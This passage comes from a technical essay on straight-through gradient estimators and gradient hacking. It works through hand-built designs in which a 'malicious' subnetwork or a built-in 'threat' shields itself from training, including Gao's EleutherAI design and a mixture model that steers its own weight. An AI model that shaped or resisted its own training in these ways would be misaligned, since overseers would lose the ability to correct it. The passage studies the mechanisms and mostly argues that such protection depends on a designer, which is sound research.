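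These results show that gradient descent can train weights whose true derivatives are zero almost everywhere. The networks were small image classifiers, so the results do not establish that much larger models can lose as much precision without harm.

### Clipped estimators

With a derivative of 1 everywhere, training can push a value further and further past a threshold without changing the output. Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues (2016), in *Binarized Neural Networks*, made the activations binary as well as the weights, and used a rule that stops the gradient at large values:

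∂L/∂*u* = ∂L/∂sign(*u*) if |*u*| ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise

They report that performance was significantly worse without this cut-off. Their networks misclassified 10.15% and 11.40% of the CIFAR-10 test images in two implementations, close to several results for ordinary networks at the time. The rule is still used, for example in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026).

A parameter outside the range is immune to any loss on the output while it stays there. Suppose we replace round(*b*) with sign(*b*) in the two-parameter network and use the clipped rule, with *a* = 1, *b* = 0.95 and a target of 3. The output is 2 and the rule gives *b* a derivative of −1, so *b* rises to 1.05. This is outside the range, so the loss can no longer move *b*. Weight decay by a factor of 0.99999 per step would bring it back into range after about 4,900 steps.

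Limiting the stored weights to the range from −1 to 1, as in BinaryConnect, prevents this. Courbariaux and colleagues instead justify the limit by noting that the stored weights would otherwise grow very large with no effect on their signs.

The clipped rule can also keep most gradients from reaching the weights that feed into a neuron. Suppose a neuron outputs sign(*u*), where *u* is a weighted sum of its inputs. If *u* follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, about 68% of training examples put *u* between −1 and 1 and pass a gradient to the incoming weights. Multiplying those weights by 100 doesn't change the neuron's output, but fewer than 1% of examples now fall within that range, so the weights hardly train.

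Here the protection depends on both the code and the weights. A designer wrote the flat regions into the backward pass, and the size of the weights determines how often the neuron's input lands in them. Replacing the large weights with small random ones would let the gradient through again, as would replacing the clipped rule with the identity rule. Under the identity rule, the large weights would receive a gradient on every example that has one at the neuron's output. Training could in principle produce the large weights, but they would protect nothing without the clipped rule. Courbariaux and colleagues normalize the values that enter each sign function, which cancels the effect of scaling up the incoming weights.

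### Codebooks in vector-quantized autoencoders

A vector-quantized autoencoder compresses an image into a set of entries from a codebook. The encoder turns the image into vectors, the network replaces each vector with the nearest codebook entry, and the decoder reconstructs the image from those entries. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017) trains the encoder by copying the gradient from the decoder's input to the encoder's output. For an encoder output *z* and its nearest entry *e*, *Learning Product Codebooks using Vector Quantized Autoencoders for Image Retrieval* (2018) writes the decoder's input as

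*z* + sg(*e* − *z*)

The value is *e*, but *e* appears only inside the stop-gradient, so the reconstruction loss, which measures how far the decoder's output is from the original image, gives the codebook no gradient. Without the estimator, the selected entry would feed directly into the decoder and receive a gradient, while the encoder would receive none because it affects the output only through a discrete choice.

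The codebook therefore needs a loss of its own. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* adds two terms:

L = reconstruction loss + ‖sg(*z*) − *e*‖² + β·‖*z* − sg(*e*)‖²

The first added term, the codebook loss, moves the selected entry towards the encoder's output. The second, the commitment loss, is weighted by β and keeps the encoder's output close to the entry.

For a small example, let the codebook contain the numbers −1, 1 and 4, and let the encoder output 0.6, so that the nearest entry is 1. Suppose the decoder returns its input unchanged, the target is 1.5, the reconstruction loss is half the squared error, and β is 0.25. The reported derivatives are:

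| Training rule | Encoder output | Selected entry (1) | Other entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction loss, no estimator | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Reconstruction loss, straight-through | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| All three losses, straight-through | −0.7 | 0.8 | 0 |

In the last row, a step at a learning rate of 0.1 raises the encoder's output to 0.67 and lowers the entry to 0.92. This moves the entry away from the target, and the reconstruction loss rises from 0.125 to 0.168. The entry continues down to about 0.84. The target affects the codebook only through the encoder, whose output eventually overtakes the entry and draws it back up until both settle at 1.5.

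The copied gradient is also slightly wrong for the encoder. The derivative at the entry is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, but it would have been 0.6 − 1.5 = −0.9 if the decoder had received the encoder's own output. The difference of 0.4 equals the distance between the output and the entry. *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (2026) derives a general bound on this error in terms of that distance.

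Some designers replace the codebook loss with training code that sets each codebook entry to a running average of the encoder outputs assigned to it, a method explained in the textbook *Generative Models* (2026). The codebook then changes throughout training without receiving any gradient, like the routing biases in mixture-of-experts models.

Neither method updates an entry that no encoder output selects. In the example, −1 and 4 receive no gradient from any of the three losses. They are immune parameters, but they have no influence on the output unless the encoder changes enough to select them. Researchers call it codebook collapse when many entries go unused. *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (2026) describes this as a longstanding problem that can be worse in large codebooks. *Enhancing Vector Quantization with Distributional Matching*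 (2025) found that both the codebook loss and the running average worked well only when the codebook's initial entries had a distribution similar to that of the encoder's outputs.

One remedy bypasses the gradient. *NSVQ* (2026) counts how often each entry is used during a pass through the data, then overwrites the inactive ones with copies of active ones, optionally with a little noise. *Beyond Stationarity* (2026) proposes a change to the straight-through formula instead. For every unselected entry *c* it adds the term

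*k*·*c* − sg(*k*·*c*)

where *k* is larger for entries closer to the current sample. The term is always zero in the forward pass, so the output does not change. In the backward pass, if we treat *k* as a constant, its derivative with respect to *c* is *k*. At a width setting of 1, the formula for *k* gives 0.28 for the entry −1 in the example, which would therefore receive a derivative of about −0.14. A stop-gradient can withhold a gradient from a parameter that affects the output, and this formula gives one to a parameter that does not.

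### When the substitute gradient points downhill

A straight-through gradient is generally not the gradient of any loss. The test that the temporal-difference update failed shows this for the two-parameter network. If both derivatives came from one smooth loss, the derivative for *a* would change with *b* at the same rate as the derivative for *b* changes with *a*. Between jumps, the derivative for *a* does not change with *b*, but the reported derivative for *b* changes with *a* at a rate of 1. Following such a gradient is not guaranteed to lower the loss, so its success in practice needs explaining.

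Part of the explanation is that training averages over many examples, and the average can have a slope even though each example is flat, as with the sampled tokens in the policy gradient. If a neuron's input varies continuously across examples, the share of examples in which it exceeds the threshold changes smoothly with the threshold.

Yin and colleagues used this to prove when the substitute gradient points downhill on the average loss. Their network has one layer of binary activations with shared incoming weights, followed by a trainable output layer. The proof assumes that the inputs are independent Gaussian random numbers, that a network of the same form generated the labels, and that the training data are unlimited. They compared three substitutes for the derivative of the threshold:

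- the identity, with a derivative of 1 everywhere
- the ReLU, with a derivative of 1 for positive values and 0 for negative ones
- the clipped ReLU, with a derivative of 1 between 0 and 1 and 0 elsewhere

With the ReLU or the clipped ReLU, the average substitute gradient never points against the true gradient of the average loss. If the learning rate is small enough and the incoming weights do not shrink to zero, the average loss falls at every step and training converges to a local minimum or a saddle point.

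The identity gradient can fail near certain poor local minima, where the incoming weights point in exactly the wrong direction. The true gradient leads the network towards such a minimum, but the identity gradient does not vanish there, so the loss starts to rise as the network gets close. According to the paper's formula, the identity gradient does vanish at the correct solution, so in this simple network the failure affects only undesirable solutions.

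Deeper networks behaved worse. Yin and colleagues took trained image classifiers, quantized their activations to 2 or 4 bits, and trained them further on CIFAR-10 with each substitute. The weights kept full precision. The accuracies were:

| Network and activation precision | Identity | ReLU | Clipped ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, 2 bits | 86.6% | 88.7% | 90.9% |
| VGG-11, 4 bits | 90.2% | 92.0% | 92.1% |
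| ResNet-20, 2 bits | 46.5% | 48.1% | 88.4% |
| ResNet-20, 4 bits | 54.2% | 86.6% | 91.2% |

The clipped ReLU blocks the gradient for the most values, yet it gave the best results. Its flat regions match those of the quantized activation, which stays at its lowest or highest level there. When the researchers trained the 4-bit ResNet-20 with the identity, starting from good solutions found with the other two rules, the training loss rose even at a learning rate of 0.00001, and training ended at a much worse solution. The forward pass and the loss were the same in every case, so the backward rule alone caused the difference.

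Jeong and colleagues studied how much training data the estimator needs. In their network the incoming weights are also binary, the output layer is fixed, and the inputs are again Gaussian. They use the ReLU substitute for the activations and the identity for the weights. The number of examples sufficient for the average of the weights over training to converge to the correct ones grows with *n*², where *n* is the input dimension. Their bound for convergence of the weights themselves grows with *n*⁴.

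Jeong and colleagues prove that if the labels contain noise, the binary weights repeatedly reach the correct values exactly and then leave them. The outcome of training can depend on when it stops, as in the two-parameter network. In their experiments, the estimator also failed on non-Gaussian inputs, although normalizing the data improved the results.

*Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks* (Ying, 2026) shows that in one setting, training with the identity estimator exactly follows the gradient of another loss. The result does not require Gaussian inputs. The network has binary activations, a fixed output layer, and first-layer weights that start at zero. It sorts inputs into two classes, +1 and −1, and the loss is zero once the output is on the correct side by a set margin. The network must also be wide enough for every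 correct output to meet that margin. Four neurons are enough if the margin is 1 and half the output weights are positive.

Under these conditions, the weights of every neuron remain multiples of a single vector *v*. For an input *x* with class *y*, training follows the slope of the loss

max(0, −*y*·(*v*·*x*))

where *v*·*x* is the weighted sum of the inputs. This loss is zero for a correct answer and otherwise grows with the size of the mistake. It is convex, which means that it has no poor local minima, and following its slope gives the perceptron rule. The network's actual loss is flat between jumps.

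Something similar happens in the two-parameter network. Along the line where *a* − *b* is 0.4, the updates follow the slope of a different, convex loss:

½(*b* − 1.6)² for *b* below 1.5

½(*b* − 0.6)² − 0.4 for *b* from 1.5 up to 2.5

The two pieces meet at the minimum, *b* = 1.5, which is why *b* oscillates there. The actual loss jumps from 0.005 to 0.405 at the same point. Training minimizes the substitute loss well, but that minimum is a poor stopping point for the actual loss.

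Ying also uses the substitute loss to bound the error on new data. For example, if the inputs have a length of at most 1 and a linear rule separates the classes by a distance of 0.1, one pass through 10,000 examples gives an expected error of at most 1% for the weights at a randomly chosen step. Because all the neurons share one vector, the trained network is only a linear classifier, so we can learn little about deep networks from this result. It is also consistent with the failure that Yin and colleagues found for the identity, since the output layer in their network was trainable.

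### Choosing the backward rule

The substitute derivative can also be learned. Ramapuram and Webb train a small extra network to imitate the discrete function and use its derivatives in the backward pass. The forward pass still uses the discrete function, and they discard the extra network after training. In one experiment, they trained networks to sort lists of numbers, using a function that returns −1, 0 or 1. The networks put 80% to 87% of lists of 15 numbers in exactly the right order, compared with 1.9% when a smooth function replaced the discrete one. They also report a 25% improvement over the straight-through estimator in an image-classification test.

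The designer can even choose a rule that makes learning harmful. In the two-parameter network, a reported derivative of −1 for round(*b*) would lower *b* from 0.6 to 0.5 in the first step, away from the value that would reduce the loss. The starting weights, the data and the loss would be the same as with a derivative of 0 or 1.

The backward rule therefore determines which parameters learn, and the designer chooses that rule. If a network's resistance to training depends on a backward rule that returns zero, replacing the rule with a straight-through estimator can reveal the dependence. A later section covers this replacement as a test.

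## Hand-built networks that rely on a blocked gradient

Researchers have tried to design gradient hackers by hand. Some of these designs fail to protect the hacking part from training. The others protect it with frozen weights, missing connections or fixed operations, all of which a person has to supply.

### The EleutherAI design

The participants in the 2021 EleutherAI discussion mostly worked with one design, which Leo Gao sets out in *Obstacles to gradient hacking*. It divides the network into these parts:

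- *h*, the honest subnetwork, learns the task that the training loss measures.
- *m*, the malicious subnetwork, learns a different task.
- *f* and *g* turn each input *x* into a training pair for *m*. *f*(*x*) is the question and *g*(*x*) is the correct answer.
- L(*m*(*f*(*x*)), *g*(*x*)) measures how far *m*'s answer is from the correct one.
- The enforcement mechanism perturbs *h*'s output by an amount that depends on L.

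The perturbation raises the training loss, so if nothing else can reduce it, gradient descent should improve *m* at its own task as a side effect.

The malicious task can be substantial even though its data come from the ordinary inputs. In Gao's example, a network sorts scientific papers by subject. If *f* extracts the body of a paper and *g* extracts the abstract, *m* learns to write summaries, which is not part of the network's assigned task.

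The design works only if training does not change *f*, *g*, L or the enforcement mechanism. Otherwise gradient descent can disable the enforcement mechanism or make *m*'s task easier, eventually until the task has the same answer for every input. Gao adds that L and the enforcement mechanism must let gradients through, because otherwise *m* would receive none.

This second requirement rules out a stop-gradient or staircase on L or the enforcement mechanism, because the gradient travels backward from the output through the enforcement mechanism and then L to reach *m*. From *m* it continues to *f*, and it reaches *g* directly from L. A stop-gradient or staircase on the outputs of *f* and *g* therefore protects both of them and still lets *m* train.

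### A version with three parameters

A small version of the design shows the difference. Let *x* = 1 and let *f* return its input unchanged. The malicious subnetwork answers *v*·*x* and the correct answer is *r*·*x*, so

L = ½(*v* − *r*)²

The honest subnetwork already outputs the target of 3. The enforcement mechanism adds *c*·L to this output on half of the training examples and subtracts it on the other half, in a pattern that *h* cannot predict. The average gradient on *h* is then zero, so *h* cannot learn to cancel the perturbation. The training loss is

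½(*c*·L)²

Training starts with *v* = 0, *r* = 2 and *c* = 0.5. L is 2, the perturbation is 1 and the loss is 0.5. The reported derivatives depend on what the designer blocks:

| Change to the code | *v* (malicious subnetwork) | *r* (its target) | *c* (enforcement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Stop-gradient on *g*(*x*) | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Stop-gradient on the perturbation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
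| Stop-gradient on *g*(*x*), *c* frozen | −1 | 0 | none |

Without protection, the largest derivative is the one that weakens the enforcement mechanism. After ten steps at a learning rate of 0.1, *c* has fallen from 0.5 to 0.03 and the loss is about 0.001. The malicious subnetwork has barely begun to learn, with *v* at 0.16, and the target *r* has dropped to 1.84. If the designer froze *c* but left *r* trainable, *v* and *r* would meet at 1, so *m* would learn a different task from the one the designer chose.

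A stop-gradient on the perturbation prevents training from changing any of the three parameters. The output stays wrong by 1 for any number of steps, but *m* learns nothing, which defeats the purpose. Only the last row gives the result Gao wanted. There, *v* rises towards 2, passing 1.8 after just under 1,000 steps, while *r* and *c* stay where the designer put them.

When *v* reaches 2, the perturbation disappears and every derivative is zero, so the designer could remove the protection without affecting the network. This happens only because the malicious task in the example has an exact solution. No subnetwork could predict the abstract of every paper word for word, so on that task L would stay above zero, and training would weaken the enforcement mechanism as soon as the designer unfroze it.

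### Normalized attention and other ways to protect the parts

Gao considered using another part of the network, *h*, to protect L and the enforcement mechanism. If *h* relied on a component's output, a change to that component would hurt *h*, and gradient descent would reverse the change. This might suit *f* and *g*, since a network that sorts papers could well use the text that *f* picks out. But *Obstacles to gradient hacking* calls this arrangement unstable, because it holds *f* in place only if *f* is already as useful to *h* as it can be. Otherwise training moves *f* to wherever *h* benefits most. The rest of the network is unlikely to have much use for the outputs of L and the enforcement mechanism, so this method does not help protect them.

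Gao concluded that the best option was probably to use an operation already fixed in the architecture. The candidate was attention, the layer in which language models combine information from different positions in a text. An attention layer multiplies a vector called the query, component by component, with each of several vectors called keys, and adds up the products to get a score for each key. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the layer outputs the weighted average of another set of vectors, the values.

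In Gao's arrangement, the query is *m*'s answer, the key is the correct answer *g*(*x*), and the value is *h*'s output. A good answer by *m* gets a high score, so more of *h*'s output passes through. The comparison replaces L, and the weighted average replaces the enforcement mechanism. Neither operation has parameters for gradient descent to change, but both are smooth, so gradients pass through them to *m*.

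Ordinary attention scores depend on the query's length as well as its direction, so gradient descent could weaken the perturbation by making *m*'s answers longer instead of more accurate. Suppose the correct answer is the vector (1, 0). The query (1, 0) matches it exactly and scores 1, but the query (3, 4), which points about 53 degrees away, scores 3. If the only other key in the layer scores 0, the softmax gives *h*'s output a weight of 0.73 for the exact match and 0.95 for the poor one. Scaling queries and keys to length 1 before computing the scores prevents this. The poor match then scores 0.6 and gets a weight of 0.65, below the exact match's 0.73.

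Gao noted that some architectures of the time came close to what the design needed, but that no one could rely on this across architectures. In the normalized version, the designer would still have to protect the trained matrices that produce the queries, keys and values in a standard attention layer. The honest subnetwork could also compensate for a constant weight. If the weight is 0.65, the other value is zero and the target is 3, *h* only has to learn to output about 4.6.

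Even if the design had matched an existing layer perfectly, the protection would not have been learned. The people who designed attention supplied the fixed comparison for other reasons, and a particular setting of the weights would only have put it to a new use.

That left *f* and *g*, for which Gao suggested a staircase, token sampling in reinforcement learning, or rounding errors. None of these led to a working example.

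### Freezing the weights

Freezing would have met both of Gao's requirements, since gradients still pass through a frozen layer. In the three-parameter version, freezing *c* and *r* is enough for *m* to learn the malicious task. In a larger network, the designer would also have to freeze every weight that carries the perturbation from the enforcement mechanism to the output, or training could remove the perturbation along the way. Conjecture lists the places where gradient descent would disrupt such a subnetwork: its internal workings, its inputs, its outputs, the part of the network it manipulates, and that part's path to the loss. Gradient descent changes all of these at the same time.

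A programmer has to freeze a network's weights in the training code, so freezing is a designer-supplied block. The network cannot freeze them itself by computing something in the forward pass.

The stated goal of the EleutherAI project excluded this solution. A comment under the post says the aim was to handcraft weights for a "reasonably noncontrived" architecture in which ordinary training teaches the malicious subnetwork its task "without the entire mesaoptimizer falling apart in the process". Another participant objected that even success would not count as gradient hacking, because a real gradient hacker would need a model of the training process. On this view, the project was looking for techniques that a gradient hacker might use. The distinction also matters for frozen networks, because the *m* in the three-parameter version contains no model of training and all the steering comes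 from the arrangement around it.

### Full and partial loss landscapes

Seven weeks later, Gao explained in *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* (2021) why the attempt had stalled. A loss landscape is the loss as a function of the parameters, like the height of the ground at each point on a map. If the training data are fixed, the landscape over all the parameters is fixed too. The weights determine only the network's position on the landscape, so no setting of them can change its shape.

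It can seem otherwise because we tend to hold the hacker's own parameters fixed and ask how the loss depends on the rest. This gives a slice of the full landscape, and the hacker's parameters do determine the slice's shape. In the three-parameter version, the slice at *r* = 2 and *c* = 0.5 is lowest at *v* = 2, which is where the designer wants *m* to go. At *c* = 0 the slice is flat, so the gradient doesn't move *v*.

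Gao had hoped to handcraft a hacker whose parameters were stable and gave the slice the right shape. At first, training did push the rest of the model in the right direction. But the hacker's parameters are also part of the model, so they drifted, and the slice changed with them. Gao had been looking for a form of gradient protection that would work in ordinary architectures, and came to think the difficulty was fundamental.

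Freezing the hacker's parameters makes an example easy to build, because training can then move only along the slice of the landscape where those parameters stay fixed. Gao's question was whether a point on the full landscape could have the same effect, so frozen examples do not bear on it.

Gao argues that a proposal for gradient hacking must take one of three forms. It can show that training ends in a local minimum, a point where any small change raises the loss, and that this minimum also suits the hacker's objective. It can identify a defect that keeps training from reaching a minimum, such as a stop-gradient or rounding. Or it can rely on a loss that changes during training, as in reinforcement learning, where the model's actions affect its later training data. Gao also mentions activation functions with many separate flat regions, which could give training many bad places to stop, but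 expects this only in contrived architectures. A person would have to choose such a function, just as a person has to insert a stop-gradient.

### A layer that never connects to the output

A designer can also block a gradient by leaving out a connection. This came up when Larsen and Kwa (2023), in *Challenge*, asked readers of an online forum to construct a gradient hacker or prove that none can exist under their conditions. They required a network that takes its own weights as input and has some internal values equal to the gradient of its loss. Training also had to return the network to a particular set of weights from any nearby starting point, even though better weights exist elsewhere.

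John Wentworth replied with a shortcut. He proposed choosing a network and dataset with a local minimum that is not the best one, so that training returns to it anyway, and then adding a layer that computes the gradient but does not connect to the output.

For an example of such a layer, take the plain two-parameter network with *x* = 1 and a target of 3. The derivative of the loss is *a* + *b* − 3 for both parameters. A side layer can compute it as

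*s* = *c*₁·*a* + *c*₂·*b* + *c*₃

with *c*₁ = 1, *c*₂ = 1 and *c*₃ = −3. At *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.6, *s* is −1.4, which is the correct derivative. Since *s* goes nowhere, the loss does not depend on the three new parameters and they receive no gradient.

Another reader, abhayesian, pointed out that this breaks the requirement that training return to the same weights. The side layer's parameters don't affect the loss, so their gradient is zero and training leaves them at whatever values they have. If someone changes *c*₁ to 1.1, *s* is no longer the gradient, and training does not change *c*₁ back. Weight decay would make this worse by shrinking all three parameters.

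Wentworth agreed and suggested hardcoding the parameters. The layer would then always compute the gradient correctly, but only because the designer had fixed its parameters.

Larsen thought the original shortcut felt like cheating and added a condition to exclude it. The network has to be fully connected, with parameters connecting the internal gradient computation to the output. The network can read all its weights as input only if its layers share weights, so Larsen also had to restrict the sharing rule, which turns the trainable parameters into the layers' weights. The rule has to be differentiable and allow every weight to take any value between −1 and 1. This excludes rules that fix any weight at zero or another constant.

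The condition makes a large difference even in the small example. Suppose *a* and *b* stay at 1 and 0.6, and a new trainable weight *k*, starting at 0, connects *s* to the output:

output = *a* + *b* + *k*·*s*

The output is still 1.6, but the derivative of the loss with respect to *k* is now (−1.4)·(−1.4) = 1.96, so gradient descent makes *k* negative. At *k* = −1, the error computed by the side layer cancels the error in the output, so the output is 3 and the loss is zero.

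While the side layer is disconnected, it also has no influence on training. The network returns to its poor local minimum because of the data and the rest of the architecture, and would do so even if the designer deleted the layer. As with a subnetwork multiplied by zero, the loss doesn't change the layer's parameters because the layer has no effect on the output.

### A mixture with a threat written in by hand

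A frozen part can have a strong effect on training if its behavior depends on the trainable parameters. Suppose a network mixes two complete models, with weight *w* on the first and 1 − *w* on the second. The first solves the task perfectly and has a loss of 0. The second pursues some other objective and has a loss of at least 0.1. The overall loss is the weighted sum of their losses, and gradient descent trains only *w*.

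If the second model's loss is always 0.1, the overall loss is 0.1·(1 − *w*), which falls as *w* rises. With a learning rate of 0.1, training raises *w* from 0.5 to 1 in 50 steps, which removes the second model.

Now let the designer show *w* to the second model and program it to perform worse as *w* grows, so that its loss is

ℓ(*w*) = 0.1 + 0.15·*w*/(1 − *w*)

At *w* = 0.5 this is 0.25. The overall loss becomes

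(1 − *w*)·ℓ(*w*) = 0.1 + 0.05·*w*

This rises with *w*, so gradient descent lowers *w* and removes the perfect model, which has a loss of 0. Starting from *w* = 0.5, the removal takes 100 steps and leaves the network with a loss of 0.1.

The second model has steered its own training, and its behaviour depends on a signal about the weights, much as in Hubinger's original example. But the designer built in everything the threat depends on. Networks in training do not usually receive their own weights as input. The designer derived the formula for ℓ by working out in advance which function would make the overall loss rise with *w*. And neither model's internal parameters can train, so training cannot weaken the threat.

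To see how much depends on freezing, replace the 0.15 with a trainable parameter *k* that cannot go below zero. The overall loss is then

0.1·(1 − *w*) + *k*·*w*

Its derivative is *k* − 0.1 with respect to *w* and *w* with respect to *k*. In the first step, *w* falls only from 0.5 to 0.495, while *k* falls from 0.15 to 0.1, which makes the derivative with respect to *w* zero. In the second step, *k* falls to about 0.05, and from the third step on, *w* rises. Gradient descent has removed the threat and goes on to remove the second model.

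A stop-gradient would not work in place of freezing here. If the designer puts one on the copy of *w* that the second model reads, the software treats ℓ as a constant. At *w* = 0.5, it then computes a derivative of −0.25 instead of 0.05, so training increases *w* even though this raises the true loss. This is the update that the threat was meant to prevent. Gradients therefore have to pass through the frozen model, as they do through L and the enforcement mechanism in Gao's design.

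The weighted sum of losses is also the designer's choice. Networks normally combine outputs and compute one loss from the result. If the target is 3 and two models output 2 and 4, each has a loss of ½, but their average output is exactly right and has a loss of 0. When the first model is always correct and the loss is half the squared error, mixing the outputs gives an overall loss of

(1 − *w*)²·ℓ(*w*)

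With the formula for ℓ above, this falls as *w* rises, for every *w* between 0 and 1. Gradient descent therefore removes the second model even though all its internal parameters are frozen. To prevent this, the designer would have to add a threat that grows faster than 1/(1 − *w*)².

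## Whether a network can learn the same protection with ordinary layers

Without a designer's help, a gradient hacker would have to protect itself with ordinary trainable layers. The gradient formula for a linear layer shows how hard this is when the layer is in use during training.

### The gradient of a linear layer

A linear layer turns a list of inputs *u* into a list of outputs

*v* = *W*·*u* + *b*

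where *W* is a table of weights and *b* a list of biases. Most parameters in a language model belong to layers of this form. Write δ for the error signal, the derivative of the loss with respect to *v*. The weight in row *i* and column *j* affects output *i* at a rate of *u*ⱼ, so the chain rule gives

∂L/∂*W* = δ·*u*ᵀ

∂L/∂*b* = δ

∂L/∂*u* = *W*ᵀ·δ

The first line is a table with δᵢ·*u*ⱼ in row *i* and column *j*. With *u* = (1, 2) and δ = (0.5, −1), the four weights have derivatives of 0.5, 1, −1 and −2. The last line is the signal that the layer passes back to earlier layers.

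On a single example, all the weights stay put only if *u* = 0 or δ = 0. If *u* is zero, no information enters the layer and its output is always *b*. If δ is zero, no gradient leaves the layer for anything before it. A frozen layer escapes both conditions, because the optimizer skips the update whatever δ·*u*ᵀ is:

| Layer | Does input information pass forward? | Can a gradient pass back? | Do the weights change? |
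|---|---|---|---|
| Trainable, *u* and δ non-zero | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trainable, *u* = 0 | No | Yes | No, but the biases do |
| Trainable, δ = 0 | Yes | No | No |
| Frozen | Yes | Yes | No |

Gao's enforcement mechanism needs the last row, which an ordinary trainable layer cannot provide on a single example.

### Cancellation across a batch

The exception is that training usually averages the gradient over a batch of examples, and the average can be zero even when the individual gradients are not. For example, suppose a layer *v* = *w*·*u* with *w* = 2 takes its input from an earlier layer *u* = *p*·*x* + *q* with *p* = 0 and *q* = 1, and the loss is half the squared error.

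| Example | *x* | Target | *u* | *v* | δ | Gradient on *w* | Gradient on *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| B | −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

The average gradient on *w* is zero, so *w* behaves like a frozen weight for one step, even though information passes forward and a gradient passes back on both examples.

The cancellation ends once the first layer starts to train. The average gradient on *p* is −2, so at a learning rate of 0.1 *p* rises to 0.2. The inputs to the second layer are then 1.2 and 0.8, and the gradients on *w* are −0.72 and 0.48. Their average is −0.12, so *w* starts to move. The cancellation also depends on each batch containing both examples. If the software draws two examples at random with replacement, half of all batches contain the same example twice, and *w* moves by 0.1 in one direction or the other.

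To keep its weights fixed this way, a network would have to maintain the balance while the rest of it trains and the batches vary. Beren Millidge's Conjecture post on gradient hacking lists this averaging among the practical weak points of gradient descent.

### Why a continuous function cannot be a staircase

A staircase function meets the δ = 0 condition for everything before it while still passing information forward. The question is whether ordinary layers can compute one. In *Obstacles to gradient hacking*, Gao suggested ruling out "anything weird like a staircase" by requiring the function to be continuous everywhere and differentiable everywhere except at a countable set of points, meaning points that can be numbered one by one.

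Under this condition, a function of one number whose derivative is zero wherever it exists must be constant. If the derivative fails to exist at only a few points, the slope is zero between neighbouring ones, so the function keeps a single value there. It would have to jump to take another value on the next stretch, and a continuous function has no jumps. The result also holds for infinitely many such points if they are countable.

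Gao chose a condition stronger than continuity but weaker than differentiability at every point. Continuity alone is not enough, because the Cantor function rises continuously from 0 to 1 even though its slope is zero outside an uncountable set of total length zero. Requiring a derivative at every point would exclude ReLU, the common activation function that returns positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, because it has a kink at zero. A ReLU network has only finitely many kinks as a function of any one number, so it satisfies Gao's condition whatever its weights are. Floating-point rounding does not satisfy the condition, and Gao treats it as a separate way for the protection to arise.

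The same argument answers a proposal from the comments under Gao's post. A reader suggested that a network could protect a piece of logic by containing two copies, each sufficient to produce the output that the hacker wants. Changing a weight in one copy would then have no effect, so its gradient would be close to zero. Gao replied that gradient descent changes both copies at once, and then gave a proof. Let *C*(*f*₁, *f*₂) combine the outputs of the copies. Protection requires both derivatives of *C* to be zero whenever the copies agree. Now define *g*(*x*) = *C*(*x*, *x*), the combined output when both copies return *x*. By the chain rule

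*g*′(*x*) = ∂*C*/∂*f*₁ + ∂*C*/∂*f*₂ = 0

for every *x*, so *g* is constant. The rest of the network gets the same value whatever the two copies agree on.

If the network averages the two copies and both return 2, the average is 2, and its derivative with respect to each copy is ½. Redundancy therefore halves the gradient on each copy but doesn't remove it.

The proof does not rule out a *C* that depends on the copies when they disagree. For example, *C* = −(*f*₁ − *f*₂)² has zero slope wherever they agree and falls when they differ. Such a function could penalise disagreement but could not pass on what the copies had computed.

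### An imitation staircase

Ordinary layers can approximate a staircase by replacing each jump with a steep ramp. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, used this construction against CLEVER, a score that estimates an image classifier's robustness from its gradients at randomly sampled inputs. If the ramps are narrow enough, nearly every sampled gradient is zero, so a fragile classifier gets a high robustness score. A staircase with 255 steps inside a model only reduces the precision of the values passing through it to 8 bits.

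For a smaller version, let *s* rise from 0 to 1 in ten ramps, each 0.001 wide and 0.1 high. Two ReLU units are enough for a ramp that starts at *c*:

100·ReLU(*z* − *c*) − 100·ReLU(*z* − *c* − 0.001)

The slope is 100 on the ramps, which cover 1% of the interval, and zero on the other 99%. The average slope is therefore 0.01 × 100 = 1, the same as if the function returned its input unchanged. Narrower ramps would be steeper in proportion, because the average slope over the interval always equals the total rise.

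Suppose earlier layers compute a value *z* that is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the training examples, and the loss has a derivative of −1 with respect to *s*(*z*) on every example. The gradient at *z* would be −1 on every example without the staircase, but with it the gradient is −100 on one example in a hundred and zero on the rest. This makes training much noisier, but on average it still moves the earlier layers by the same amount.

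Gradient clipping can slow the training of the protected part considerably, but it doesn't stop it. Engineers often cap the size of the gradient before each update so that a few extreme values don't destabilise training. If the code processes one example at a time and caps the gradient at 1, the rare −100 becomes −1 and the average falls from −1 to −0.01, which makes training through the staircase a hundred times slower. With batches of 64, about 47% of batches contain an example on a ramp. The average gradient in those batches is at least 1.56 in size, which the code cuts to 1, so the overall average is about −0.47.

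A parameter with the same value for every example is better protected. In the two-parameter network, let *q*(*b*) = *s*(*b*), with ramps starting at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. At *b* = 0.6 the staircase is flat and returns 0.6, so *b* gets no gradient on any example, as with true rounding.

However, the staircase consists of trainable weights. At *b* = 0.6, six ramps lie below *b*, and both ReLU units of each are active. These units have non-zero inputs and a non-zero error signal, so δ·*u*ᵀ is not zero for their weights. The flat stretch depends on exact cancellation between pairs of outgoing weights of 100 and −100. Suppose we train only these outgoing weights, *a* and *b*. The output starts at 1.6 and the target is 3. After one step at a learning rate of 0.1, the slope of the staircase at *b* has risen from 0 to 0.50, and its value from 0.6 to 0.80. In the second step, the derivative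 for *b* is about −0.53, and *b* begins to move.

The example supports Gao's doubt that a learned staircase would stay stable. Ordinary layers can represent a good imitation, but a single training step can ruin it. A designer could prevent this by freezing the staircase, but the protection would then come from the designer.

### Threats that depend on a change in the objective

Hubinger originally proposed a model that would fail badly if training changed its objective. This did not require a flat function. But if a loss is smooth and a tiny increase in a parameter raises it, an equally tiny decrease lowers it. A smooth check therefore cannot penalise small changes in both directions, and a failure that begins only after a larger change does not affect the slope at the current parameters.

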